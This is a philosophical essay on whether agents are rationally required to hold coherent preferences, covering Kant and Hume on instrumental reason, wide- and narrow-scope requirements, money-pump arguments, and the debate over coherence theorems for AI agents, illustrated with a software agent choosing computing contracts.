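The claim that an agent ought to act on its coherent preferences requires treating preferences as mental states and adding a rule that the agent should choose what it prefers. If preferences are instead dispositions to choose, an agent that regularly chose otherwise would not have those preferences.

If an agent can have a preference without acting on it, neither its behaviour nor a ranking in its memory is enough to show what it prefers. The software agent uses its ranking only to find the contract at the bottom, so the ranking looks more like a list of things to avoid. To show that the agent prefers A, we would need other evidence, for instance that it recommends A to its owner, makes plans that depend on getting A, or treats its purchases of C as mistakes to correct.

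The choice rule also needs its own defence. Wedgwood mentions a more basic challenge to the Humean, which is to explain what authority our preferences have over us if we can resist them. The axioms cannot explain this authority, since the agent that signs C satisfies all of them.

Finally, an argument must use the same one of the two readings of "preference" throughout. Completeness, for example, holds automatically only if preferences are dispositions to choose. Someone who relies on this to establish that an agent's preferences are complete, and then concludes that the agent ought to act on them, has changed the meaning of "preference".

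## Hypothetical requirements and what follows from them

An agent's own goals might create an obligation that the axioms don't contain. Suppose the software agent wants to spend its owner's money well, but its circular preferences let a trader charge it for pointless swaps. Then it seems that the agent ought to break the circle, just as someone who wants to catch a train ought to leave the house in time. This argument doesn't depend on what every agent ought to want, but it does assume that wanting something can put an agent under a requirement, and it turns out to be hard to say exactly how.

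### Kant on means, Hume on ends

The classic account is Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which divides imperatives into two kinds. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as necessary for getting something else that one wills, or might will. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, without reference to any further end.

Hypothetical imperatives take the end as given. Kant wrote that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing someone are of equal worth, insofar as each achieves its aim perfectly. He treated happiness as a special case because one can safely assume that every human being wants it. Advice on how to be happy therefore applies to everyone, but it is still hypothetical because it recommends actions only as a means to happiness.

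Kant thought the requirement to will the means to one's ends needed little explanation. He held that people who will an end also will the indispensable means in their power, insofar as reason has decisive influence on their actions. He called this analytic, meaning that it follows from the concepts involved, because willing a result as something I will bring about already includes thinking of myself as acting to bring it about. For example, I have to learn from geometry that reliably bisecting a line requires drawing two arcs from its endpoints. But if I know this and fully will to bisect the line, I also will to draw the arcs.

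The condition about reason's influence matters because human beings can will an end and still shrink from the means, so it makes sense to tell them what they ought to do. Kant held that a "holy will" that always did what reason recommends would conform to the same laws, but that no imperatives would apply to it. Similarly, if a machine's construction guaranteed that it took the means to its ends, we could describe the rule it conformed to, but there would be no point in telling it to conform.

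Kant also believed in categorical imperatives. Hume had argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason cannot oppose our ends. He held that we learn from reasoning how ideas are related or what causes what, and that neither kind of information moves us unless we already care about something it concerns. He added that passions, unlike beliefs, do not represent anything, so they cannot be false. In his example, being angry no more refers to another object than being over five feet tall does.

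Hume thought we could call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief that something exists, or when we choose means that are insufficient for our end because we are wrong about causes. Even then, he said, the mistake is strictly in the judgement. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or to prefer what we admit is our own lesser good.

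Neither of Hume's cases covers the software agent, which has accurate information about the speed, reliability and price of every contract and still has circular preferences. So a Humean who calls those preferences irrational has to add something to what Hume says here.

### What would the condition be?

If coherence is a hypothetical requirement, we need to know which end it depends on.

The agent's end could be a particular one, such as getting the fastest machines. The table of contracts ranks them A, B, C for speed, so an agent with this end should reverse its preference for C over A. If it wants reliability, the ranking is B, C, A, and it should reverse its preference for A over B. If it wants a low price, the ranking is C, A, B, and it should reverse its preference for B over C. A particular end therefore settles which preference has to change, which coherence leaves open.

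However, the requirement comes entirely from the end. An agent that ought to rank contracts by speed ought to do so whether or not its present ranking is circular. The requirement also doesn't apply to an agent that has none of the three ends. If an agent's only end is to have some contract in force, it can keep its circular ranking as long as it signs one.

The wish to avoid sure losses is a more general candidate. Perhaps we could assume that any agent has this end, as Kant does with happiness, and money-pump arguments depend heavily on whether we can. But the requirement would not apply to an agent that did not mind losing what it had.

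The condition could also be the wish to be coherent. This wish matches the requirement exactly, but few agents have it. A company that rents computing time, for example, wants the computing time and usually has no view about the structure of its preferences. The requirement would not apply to an agent without the wish. An agent with the wish could meet the requirement by making its preferences coherent, but it could also stop wishing to be coherent. Likewise, an agent under any hypothetical requirement can try to give up the end. Whether giving up the end counts as meeting the requirement or avoiding it depends on how we interpret the "if" in the requirement.

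### Wide and narrow scope

Let p stand for "the agent has the end", q for "the agent takes the necessary means", and O for "the agent ought to make it the case that". The sentence "If you have the end, you ought to take the means" could mean either of two things:

- Narrow scope: p → O(q)
- Wide scope: O(p → q)

On the narrow reading, an agent that has an end is required to take the means to it. On the wide reading, the requirement covers the whole conditional, O(p → q), where p is having the end and q is taking the means. Since p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, O(p → q) forbids having the end without taking the means. An agent can comply by taking the means or by giving up the end.

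Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* describes someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes that this requires standing in line, but does not intend to stand in line. This person is clearly making a mistake. On the narrow reading, they ought to intend to stand in line, which may be false, because perhaps they ought not to be at the fair at all. On the wide reading, they ought to avoid this combination of attitudes, which they could do by giving up the intention to ride.

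The two readings also differ in what one can infer from them. O(q) follows from p and p → O(q), but not from p and O(p → q). *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (Rippon 2011) compares the second inference with one about necessity. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. But if the cat is in fact on the mat, it doesn't follow that something is necessarily on the mat, since the mat could have been empty.

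Much of the current debate goes back to Broome's *Normative requirements (Rationality, correct reasoning)* (1999), which argues that philosophers had made mistakes by confusing requirements of this kind with reasons. Broome later preferred to say that "rationality requires" the combination, without claiming that one ought to comply. In *Is rationality normative?* (2007), he reports finding no satisfactory argument that a requirement of rationality gives anyone a reason. So O can stand for "ought" or "rationality requires", and several arguments below depend on which it is.

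The wide reading puts the conditional inside the requirement, so no condition outside it limits whom it applies to. Whatever an agent desires, it ought not to intend an end without taking the necessary means. This is a surprising result for anyone who hoped to make do with hypothetical requirements. Way explains in *Instrumental Rationality* that this looks like a requirement that does not depend on desires, which is awkward for the view that all reasons depend on them. A defender of that view could try to ground the requirement in a desire that every rational agent shares, or in a range of desires of which every rational agent has at least one. Way thinks that either claim would take considerable argument to establish.

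### The cyclic agent under both readings

If we read transitivity with narrow scope, an agent's preferences for X over Y and for Y over Z create a requirement to prefer X to Z. The software agent has three such pairs of preferences:

| Preferences the agent has | Preference it must then have |
|---|---|
| A ≻ B and B ≻ C | A ≻ C |
| B ≻ C and C ≻ A | B ≻ A |
| C ≻ A and A ≻ B | C ≻ B |

Each preference in the right-hand column is the opposite of one the agent has. If the agent obeys all three requirements at once, it will prefer A to C, C to B, and B to A, which is the same circle in reverse. Applying the rule again restores the original preferences, so an agent that kept updating all its preferences at once by this rule would alternate between the two circles forever.

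The agent does better if it obeys one requirement at a time. Suppose it starts with the top row and comes to prefer A to C. It no longer prefers C to A, so the other two requirements no longer apply, and its ranking is now A, B, C. Starting with the second row would instead give B, C, A, and starting with the third would give C, A, B. The narrow rule gives no reason to start with one row rather than another.

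With wide scope, the requirement is:

O[(A ≻ B and B ≻ C) → A ≻ C]

together with the corresponding requirements for the other two pairs. These forbid the agent to hold its three preferences together, but they don't pick out one that it should give up. Any of the six possible rankings of the contracts from first to third would satisfy them.

The agent has to do slightly more than drop one preference. If it stops preferring C to A and has no preference between them, it still prefers A to B and B to C, so it still violates transitivity. It must also either come to prefer A to C or give up another preference. The agent could have started by dropping a different preference, so this does not bring back the narrow requirement.

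The agent has this freedom only if the requirement concerns preferences it holds at one time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difficulty with wide-scope requirements that link attitudes at different times. Suppose the requirement is that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C today, it prefers A to C tomorrow. By tomorrow the agent can't change what it preferred today, so it can comply only by preferring A to C. A wide-scope requirement that links preferences at different times therefore has much the same effect as a narrow-scope one.

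A wide-scope requirement therefore gives the agent little guidance, which its defenders see as an advantage. Coherence requires the agent to fix its preferences somehow, and the agent can use its reasons to decide which one to change. If the company needs speed, the agent has a reason to reverse its preference for C over A.

### Preferring something terrible

The choice between the readings matters more when the requirement leads from preferences to actions. Suppose the software agent has coherent preferences and prefers a new contract, D, to all others. Under D, the supplier takes away machines that a hospital needs to monitor its patients. If we read the choice rule with narrow scope, the agent ought to sign D because it prefers D. On the wide reading, the agent ought either to sign D or to stop preferring it.

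Stephen Darwall discussed an argument of the narrow kind in *Impartial Reason* (1983), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts his example to illustrate it. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational. If this is because Jo is failing to respond to a reason, then Jo has a strong reason to kill Jay with a cleaver, and acquired it just by adopting a murderous end. Darwall rejected this explanation. Jo's attitudes are incoherent, but that does not show that Jo has any reason to use the cleaver. He said the same about the principle that an agent should maximise expected utility given its preferences and degrees of belief.

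Philosophers use the term "bootstrapping" for the unwelcome result that an agent gives itself a reason merely by having an attitude, however bad the attitude is. The same would happen with beliefs if believing something gave an agent a reason to believe whatever follows from it. Every belief would then support itself, since every proposition follows from itself.

The narrow reading may be less objectionable if it is weakened so that having the end gives the agent only some reason to take the means. The agent would then have some reason to sign D, and much stronger reasons not to. Way points out that this weaker reading no longer explains what is wrong with incoherence. It is not irrational to fail to do something you have some reason to do when other reasons outweigh it, and people often do this.

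Joseph Raz and Christine Korsgaard propose a different principle, on which an agent ought to take the necessary means only to ends it ought to pursue. This avoids bootstrapping but seems to miss some cases of irrationality. In one of Way's examples, someone chooses to go to the beach when the mountains would have been just as good. It isn't true that they ought to go to the beach, but having chosen to, they would be irrational if they took no steps to get there. Rippon adds that people can be clever or obtuse in pursuing ends they have no reason to pursue. A bungling poisoner makes a mistake about means that a competent poisoner doesn't, even though both have a bad end.

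Someone who thinks that only our desires determine what we ought to do might accept that the agent ought to sign D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button to press. On a desire-based theory he ought to press it, though presumably he ought not to if what he ought to do depends on what is valuable.

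But the narrow reading faces a problem even under a desire-based theory. The same entry describes someone who wants health above all but, out of habit, intends to have a cigarette. Lighting up is the necessary means to what he intends, yet he ought not to do it, because it conflicts with his strongest desires as a whole. A desire-based theorist can therefore accept the narrow rule for an agent's overall preferences, but not for every end the agent adopts.

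### Are all the ways out equally rational?

Critics of wide scope object that it treats every way of resolving incoherence alike. Suppose the software agent intends to get contract A, believes it must sign before noon, and does not intend to sign before noon. It could form the intention to sign, give up on A, or stop believing in the deadline. All three would satisfy the wide-scope requirement, but dropping an accurate belief because it is inconvenient seems much less rational than signing. According to the objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, giving up on A may also look more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

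John Brunero, Broome and others reply that a requirement to avoid a combination of attitudes need not also specify which attitudes an agent may base on which. Separate rules can do that, and one could forbid an agent to drop a well-supported belief merely because it lacks a certain intention. The agent that deletes the deadline would then satisfy the first requirement only by breaking this rule.

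Way instead moves the belief outside the requirement. On his view, if you believe that the means is necessary, you are rationally required to intend the means if you intend the end. The agent can now comply by signing or by giving up on A. If the agent deletes the belief, the requirement no longer applies.

The objection has little force against wide-scope transitivity. In the means-end case, a belief and two intentions play different roles, and it is plausible that some should respond to others. The cyclic agent has three preferences of the same kind. In the table above, each preference helps support two requirements and conflicts with a third, so there is no more reason to keep one than another.

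It is more of a problem for the choice rule. The agent that ranks A first but always signs C could comply with the wide-scope rule by moving C to the top of its ranking, which seems suspiciously easy. A rule about what preferences may be based on would help here too. The agent should not prefer C merely because it has been signing C, but it may stop preferring D because D would harm patients. The coherence requirement alone therefore does not settle whether changing a preference is a rational way to comply, because that depends on why the agent changes it.

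### Ends that the agent cannot change

The wide reading avoids bootstrapping because the agent can give up its end. Greenspan and, later, Kieran Setiya asked what happens when it can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending to kill a rival. Suppose the ruler is unable to alter either attitude. The argument then has three steps:

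1. The ruler ought to give up the end, give up the belief, or intend the killing.
2. The first two are impossible, so intending the killing is a necessary means to doing what the ruler ought to do.
3. If one ought to do something, one ought to take the necessary means to it. So the ruler ought to intend the killing.

Machines could easily be in this position. Suppose the software agent's designers put its preference for D in a part of the program that the agent cannot modify. It can then comply with the wide-scope choice rule only by signing D, so, by the same argument, it ought to sign D. Asking its owner to block the supplier would make D unavailable, but if the agent prefers getting D to having the supplier blocked, asking would also violate the choice rule.

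Fixed preferences can have the same effect on transitivity. If the designers fixed the agent's preferences for A over B and for B over C, the agent can comply only by preferring A to C, as on the narrow reading. If they also fixed a preference for C over A, the agent can't comply at all.

The most direct reply is to reject the principle in step 3. A possible counterexample is Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can do so only by accepting the invitation. Procrastinate would probably accept and then never write the review, so perhaps Procrastinate ought not to accept. However, Way, discussing a similar example of Broome's, notes that the means in such cases is necessary but not sufficient. Signing D is both necessary and sufficient for the agent to comply, so the objection still holds if we restrict the principle to means that are both.

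Way's own reply depends on what sort of reason there is to be coherent. Some reasons concern the benefits of having an intention, such as a large prize for intending to drink a toxin. Others concern the act itself, such as the fact that the toxin will make you ill. Way argues that only reasons of the first sort carry over from ends to means. On his view, the reason not to intend the rollercoaster ride without intending to stand in line is that the ride requires standing in line. This fact concerns the ride and the line, not the benefits of having coherent intentions, so no reason to intend to stand in line follows from it, even for someone who cannot give up the ride.

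If Way is right, the objection is still a problem for anyone who recommends coherence for its benefits, such as avoiding losses, because their reason for coherence would also be a reason to sign D. But the strength of that reason would presumably depend on the size of the benefit, and avoiding a few fees for pointless swaps matters much less than keeping a hospital's monitors running.

Michael Bratman replies that we have reason to be coherent because we have reason to govern ourselves. Someone who cannot revise an end cannot govern themselves in that area, so they have no reason to be coherent there, and no reason carries over. A machine whose designers fixed all its ends would then have no reason to be coherent at all. Brunero objects that an agent might not know that its end is fixed, and if it deliberates carefully and decides to take the means, it still seems to be governing itself.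 A machine could likewise review a goal at length without knowing that the goal could not be changed.

If O means only "rationality requires", the argument shows at most that rationality requires the agent to sign D. It could still be true that the agent ought to refuse, even though refusing would make it incoherent. But this reply leaves unexplained why the agent should care about what rationality requires.

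An agent can also be unable to change its preference because of somebody else. Way imagines an intervener who wants you to intend to smoke and who would step in only if you were about to give up the intention. A developer who restores the agent's original ranking whenever it starts to change would be in much the same position. The agent cannot stop preferring D, but the developer could let it, and could also change the ranking directly. So even if the agent can be coherent only by signing D, the developer can make it coherent without harming the hospital.

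## Money pumps as reasons to be coherent

An agent's wish to avoid sure losses could give it a reason to be coherent, which the axioms themselves do not provide. Philosophers usually connect incoherence to sure loss with a money pump, a series of trades that an agent's preferences permit or favour one by one, but that together leave it with a sure loss by its own standards.

Suppose the software agent with circular preferences holds contract A, and a trader offers it three swaps for $1 each:

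1. The agent prefers C to A, so it pays $1 and swaps A for C.
2. It prefers B to C, so it pays $1 and swaps C for B.
3. It prefers A to B, so it pays $1 and swaps B for A.

It now holds the contract it started with and is $3 poorer. Gustafsson traces the first example of this kind to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes.

The agent would be safe if it preferred C to A but not enough to give up anything to get it. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who prefers one option to another would still choose it if it were very slightly worse. He writes A− for any slightly worse version of A, so the loss doesn't have to be money. He notes that an agent that doesn't care about having more money does nothing irrational by giving it away.

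### Agents that see the trades coming

The trader succeeds here because the agent treats each swap as its last. That may show only that the agent is short-sighted, or that the trader knows something the agent doesn't. So a convincing money pump has to work on an agent that knows all the offers in advance.

Such an agent can use backward induction, which means predicting its last choice first and working backward. It knows that if it ever holds B, it will pay to get A back. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave it with A after three fees, while refusing would leave it with C after one. It prefers C, so it would refuse. Knowing this, it accepts the first swap and stops. It has paid $1 for a contract it prefers to the one it had, and nobody has exploited it.

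Wlodek Rabinowicz devised a pump for agents with foresight. The trader now makes three offers whatever happens, and repeats any offer that the agent refuses. If the agent accepts the first offer, it can expect to accept the other two and end with A, minus the fees. If it refuses the first offer, it can expect to accept C the second time and then swap C for B. It prefers A minus the fees to B, so it accepts all three offers. However, this reasoning relies on the strong assumption that the agent trusts itself to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally.

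Gustafsson avoids this problem with a pump that takes its payment at the start. The agent holds A, and the trader announces three offers, each of which it will hear only if it refuses the one before:

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The agent would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. At the second offer it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus $1 and B, and the agent pays the dollar. It pays $1 to end the trading, although it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. Each choice that backward induction recommends ends the game, so the agent never has to predict what it would do after a mistake. If the agent's preferences don't change when every option becomes a cent better, Gustafsson can extend the series of offers until the agent pays more than $1 million.

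One could object that paying the dollar is sensible, since the agent can't make its later self turn down B and C. Gustafsson agrees, but he is criticizing the circular preferences, which prevent the agent from keeping A for free.

His argument also covers some cases in which the agent is merely indifferent. The coffee drinker who can't taste a single extra lump of sugar will presumably choose the cheaper cup when the taste seems the same. So the drinker prefers one lump to two lumps with a one-cent charge, and two lumps with a one-cent charge to three lumps with a two-cent charge. But the drinker also prefers three lumps with a two-cent charge to one lump, because three lumps taste noticeably better. These preferences form a strict cycle, which the trader can use to take the drinker's money repeatedly.

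### A pump for preferential gaps

An agent that lacks a preference is harder to exploit. Suppose the software agent no longer counts wins and can't compare A, which is fast, with B, which is reliable. It prefers A to A−, which is A with a $10 surcharge, but it can't compare A− with B either. It therefore has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two options (A ≻ A−, A ∥ B, A− ∥ B).

Ruth Chang suggested a pump for preferences like these in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in detail. It has two choice points, or nodes:

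- At node 1, the agent can keep A or give it up and go on to node 2.
- At node 2, it can take B or A−.

At node 1, the agent may go on, since this could get it B, which it doesn't rank below A. At node 2, it may take A−, which it doesn't rank below B. But if it does both, it ends up with A− when it could have had A, so it has followed a dominated strategy.

The agent's preferences permit this loss but don't require it. The agent could have kept A at node 1 or taken B at node 2 without acting against any preference. The trader also isn't guaranteed a profit and may only end up exchanging B for A. In the upfront pump, by contrast, the cyclic agent's preferences require it to pay.

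Gustafsson tries to turn this into a pump that forces the loss. He argues that going on at node 1 and then taking A− is irrational as a sequence, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational. The choice at node 2 can't be, because A is no longer available and the agent has no preference between the remaining options, so the choice at node 1 must be. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so going on at node 1 is irrational even if the agent then takes B. On this argument, an agent should never give up an option for a choice between a worse version of that option and something the agent doesn't prefer to the original.

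He then uses this rule of precaution against the agent. B− is B with a small surcharge, and the agent can't compare it with A. The agent starts with A and knows that it will face up to four choices:

1. Pay $10 and keep A, or go on.
2. Pay $20 and keep A, or go on.
3. Swap A for B, or go on.
4. Swap A for B−, or keep A for free.

At the fourth step, the agent could choose either option. At the third, continuing might leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to B, so it should take B. At the second step, it would therefore be choosing between B and A with a $20 surcharge. It can't compare them, so it might pay the $20. At the first step, then, continuing might cost it $20 and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to paying $10. So it pays the $10, although it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

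### Remembering what one has turned down

People in AI safety have often claimed that certain theorems show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, checked the theorems they cite and found that none shows this, not even the complete class theorem, which assumes complete preferences. He traces the claim to a 2007 paper in which Stephen Omohundro purported to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness.

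Some commenters thought the title misleading because von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a theorem about coherence. Thornley replied that people may use the phrase "coherence theorem" however they like, but that the claim about dominated strategies is still false. Money-pump arguments do concern such strategies, but they aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions that one can reasonably reject.

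He rejects the assumption that an agent will ignore what it has already turned down. He proposes that an agent never choose an option it ranks below one it turned down earlier. In Chang's pump, an agent with this policy that gave up A at node 1 will take B rather than A− at node 2, because it prefers A to A−. In Gustafsson's longer pump, an agent that declined to pay $10 won't pay $20 at the next step, and one that declined B won't take B−. If the agent goes on at the first step, it can therefore end up only with A or B. Neither is worse than paying $10, so the agent no longer has a reason to pay as a precaution.

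Thornley also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can use backward induction. Suppose the policy did require this at node 2 of a pump like Chang's. Because the agent turned down A and prefers A to some option X, the policy would forbid X and leave only Y, which the agent disprefers to X. By transitivity, the agent would also prefer A to Y. Every option at node 2 would be worse than A, so an agent with foresight would never have gone there.

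The original policy can go wrong when the agent learns something after making a choice. Suppose the agent turns down A to try a new supplier that looks better, and the new machines turn out to be terrible. The agent can still get A with a surcharge, but the policy forbids this because the agent prefers A without the surcharge, which it turned down earlier. It would have to keep the new machines. In reply to a commenter who raised this kind of case, Thornley restricted the policy to situations in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option.

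John Wentworth had suggested a simpler policy: trade only for something you prefer to what you have. This also defeats Chang's pump, but it can make the agent miss a gain. Suppose a trader offers the agent B in exchange for A, and then an improved version of A in exchange for B. An agent with a preferential gap between A and B will refuse the first swap and so never get the improved A.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the idea behind Thornley's policy into a formal choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first identifies the plans that its preferences currently allow. It then picks any of these plans that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to. This is a stronger guarantee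 than never being forced into a sure loss by its preferences, and it also holds when outcomes are uncertain. The preferences needn't be fully transitive, as long as no chain of weak preferences that includes a strict one leads back to where it started.

### Has the agent completed its preferences after all?

In a comment on Thornley's post, Charlie Steiner replied that an agent following Thornley's policy has complete preferences in effect. The agent may have internal gaps in its preferences and a memory of its past choices, but after enough choices, an observer will be able to describe it as acting on complete preferences. Another commenter, Lucius, added that decision theory deals only with what an agent does, so it makes no difference how the agent stores its preferences.

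Thornley accepts that once the agent has turned down B for A, it will no longer take B−, so it must act as if it prefers A to B−. But it may still lack a preference between A and B, even if either becomes slightly better. He also grants that a wide enough variety of past choices would make the agent act as if its preferences were complete, though this could take a very long time or never happen.

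Petersen argues that the process has limits. If the agent knows from the start which choices it might face, settling on one acceptable plan doesn't mean preferring it to the others. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but it still picked arbitrarily. Later unexpected choices leave the agent as free as before if they involve no new options. New options can remove some of its freedom, but not all. Suppose it can compare fast contracts with each other and reliable contracts with each other, but never a fast one with a reliable one. Its choice between the best fast contract and the best reliable one stays arbitrary, however many offers it receives.

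In the discussion below Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though its preferences were complete, and that the behaviour is what matters. Petersen answered that an agent that picks B today might pick an improved A if it faced the same choice again.

If preferences are mental states, the agent still has its gap between A and B, and following a policy doesn't fill it any more than flipping a coin would. If preferences are dispositions to choose, Wentworth has a point about an agent in the middle of a plan, but nothing required the agent to have this particular preference before it chose. The money pump therefore doesn't show that the agent was obliged to rank A and B all along.

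### May past options bear on a present choice?

Gustafsson's argument needs a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, on which only what the agent can still reach affects whether a choice is rational. At node 2 the agent can no longer get A, so on this view A shouldn't influence its choice. A forum question, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that he seems to treat agents as if they had no memory. This isn't quite right, since his agent can remember everything, but under the principle its memories don't affect which choices are rational.

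The comparison with sunk costs seems strained. The usual mistake is to choose something worse because of what one has already spent, such as sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. The agent at node 2 has no preference between B and A−, so basing its choice on the past doesn't lead it to choose an option it considers worse.

Gustafsson's rule of precaution also has the odd consequence of forbidding the agent to give up A even when it is certain that it would take B at node 2, and so runs no risk of ending up with A−. He acknowledges that his argument would fail if the agent were rationally required to follow its own tie-breaking rule, and he relies on separability to deny that it is. But an agent can follow its tie-breaking rule without being required to. If it can reliably avoid the loss without acting against any preference, it is hard to see why it has to fill the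 gap in its preferences.

Gustafsson claims only that past options don't affect what is rational. Thornley points out that predictions about artificial agents need a different version of this principle, which says that advanced agents in fact ignore past options. An agent could be built to take them into account, or could choose to.

### Independence and continuity

In Gustafsson's presentation, the money-pump argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the argument for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and the argument for continuity assumes all three. Thornley concludes that without completeness, money pumps have not established any of the other axioms. But Gustafsson's argument against strict cycles doesn't assume completeness, so it still applies to an agent with circular preferences.

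A money pump for independence can exploit someone who prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose they hold a ticket with a two-in-three chance of reaching a second round, where a coin flip decides whether they win $3 million, so their overall chance of winning is one in three. A trader tells them that he will offer $1 million for the ticket if they reach the second round.

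They know they would accept the trader's offer, so their ticket now amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they like less than the one-in-three chance they had. They would therefore pay the trader a small fee now to promise not to make the offer. But they could have kept the one-in-three chance for free by refusing the offer when it came.

Edward McClennen's resolute choice is one way to avoid exploitation. A resolute agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start, even if it would now prefer to do something else. This person could resolve to refuse the million, keep the resolution, and pay no fee. But they would be turning down a million dollars that they prefer, at that moment, to a coin flip. Under Thornley's policy, an agent with gaps never has to act against its preferences like this, so it is easier to protect from exploitation than an agent that violates independence.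 Gustafsson rejects resolute choice.

For continuity, he finds only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. Someone who would refuse any chance of death for a second candy bar would presumably still prefer two bars minus a cent to one bar. So they would pay a cent to remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of death from the two bars, and the same amount to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance.

Paying a cent for a little more safety isn't a sure loss, though it may seem an odd way to spend money. If agents ought to satisfy continuity, it must be for some reason other than avoiding sure losses.

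### Is the loss the reason?

On a practical reading of these arguments, an agent ought to be coherent because incoherence makes it lose things it cares about. This requirement is hypothetical, since it applies only if the agent cares about the loss, but that condition is easy to meet because the pump takes away whatever the agent cares about. However, the agent may not need coherence to avoid the loss. It can be pumped only by someone who knows its preferences, has the right things to trade, and wants to exploit it. An agent with cyclic preferences loses nothing if no such trader exists, and as a commenter on Thornley's post observed, it can escape every pump by refusing to trade.

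The cyclic agent would have to act against its preferences to refuse the trader's offers, and it might miss some good trades. But becoming coherent would mean no longer caring about something in the way it now does. If the software agent reverses its preference for C over A, it will pass up a contract that is better on two of its three criteria. Whether that is worth doing to save a few dollars depends on how likely the trader is to appear and how much he would take.

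On the practical reading, agents can also have reason to be incoherent. Suppose someone pays agents $100 a day to keep their preferences circular. If losses are a reason to give up circular preferences, the $100 is a better reason to keep them. Both reasons, like Way's prize for intending to drink a toxin, concern the benefits of having an attitude and don't show that anything is wrong with the attitude itself.

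David Christensen and others have offered a different reading of the related Dutch-book arguments, which concern degrees of belief. Suppose the software agent is 60% confident that a supplier will fail and 60% confident that it won't. The agent would consider 60 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the supplier fails, and also for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever happens. Christensen argues that the two prices can't both be fair, and that the guaranteed loss reveals a defect in the agent's beliefs that would be there even if it never gambled.

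Applied to preferences, this would mean that the software agent already ranks A above B when it compares them directly and below B when it compares them by way of C. Neither refusing to trade nor the eccentric's $100 would make its ranking more consistent. Gustafsson's view is similar, since he thinks it irrelevant whether a trader ever turns up. But his argument still relies on the loss, because he has to assume that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free.

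On this reading, the pump may not convince anyone who doubts that there is an inconsistency. Temkin, who rejects the demand for transitivity, could say that the agent never ranked A below B. It ranked C above A on two criteria and B above C on another two, and then a trader took advantage of it. The reading fits preferential gaps even less well. An agent that can't compare A with B has given no answer about how they rank, so it can't have given two conflicting ones. The strongest case for completeness would therefore have to be the practical one, which Thornley answers with his policy.

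Both readings also assume that the agent acts on its preferences. If its circular ranking didn't affect what it agreed to, the trader couldn't take any money from it. A money pump might therefore give an agent a reason to change its preferences, or to stop acting on some of them, but it can't show that the agent ought to act on its preferences at all.

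## Categorical requirements of coherence

A categorical requirement of coherence binds an agent whatever it wants. Suppose that no trader will ever approach the software agent with circular preferences, that its owner only ever asks it to choose between two contracts, and that it has no wish to be coherent. Its preferences then do it no harm, so no hypothetical requirement gives it a reason to change them. Anyone who still thinks it ought to change them must believe in a categorical requirement.

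### Applying to everyone and giving everyone a reason

In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), Philippa Foot pointed out that a rule can apply to people "whatever they want" without giving them a reason to follow it. Her example is the rule of etiquette that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person. If we advise someone to catch a certain train and then learn that they don't want to go anywhere, we withdraw the advice. We don't withdraw the rule about invitations when we learn that someone finds it silly and has nothing to gain by following it. The rule still applies to them, and they still break it if they ignore it, though they may have no reason to care.

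Foot used this example against Kant's view that moral requirements are categorical in a way that other requirements aren't. Moral rules apply to people regardless of what they want, but so do the rules of etiquette. To set morality apart, one would have to show that moral rules also give everyone a reason to follow them, and Foot didn't think anyone had shown this.

A rule has categorical application if people can break it whatever their ends are, and categorical authority if everyone has a reason to follow it whatever their ends are. A rule can have the first without the second. Transitivity has categorical application, because the software agent's preferences violate it no matter what the agent wants. But so would an invented rule that agents must rank contracts in alphabetical order, which the agent's preference for C over A would also violate.

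Way (2009), in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, argues that rationality at least seems to have more authority than etiquette or freemasonry, because irrationality is a serious failing and bad manners need not be. As a test, he considers someone who thinks that all talk of reasons, goodness and what people ought to do is false. This person could agree that freemasonry has requirements, but presumably not that rationality does.

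The test is evidence of what people mean by "irrational", but it doesn't show that the word applies to the software agent. Way's sceptic could agree that the agent's preferences form a circle and so violate transitivity, and would deny only that this is a failing. To show that it is a failing, we need an argument that the transitivity requirement has authority.

### A want that can't do its job

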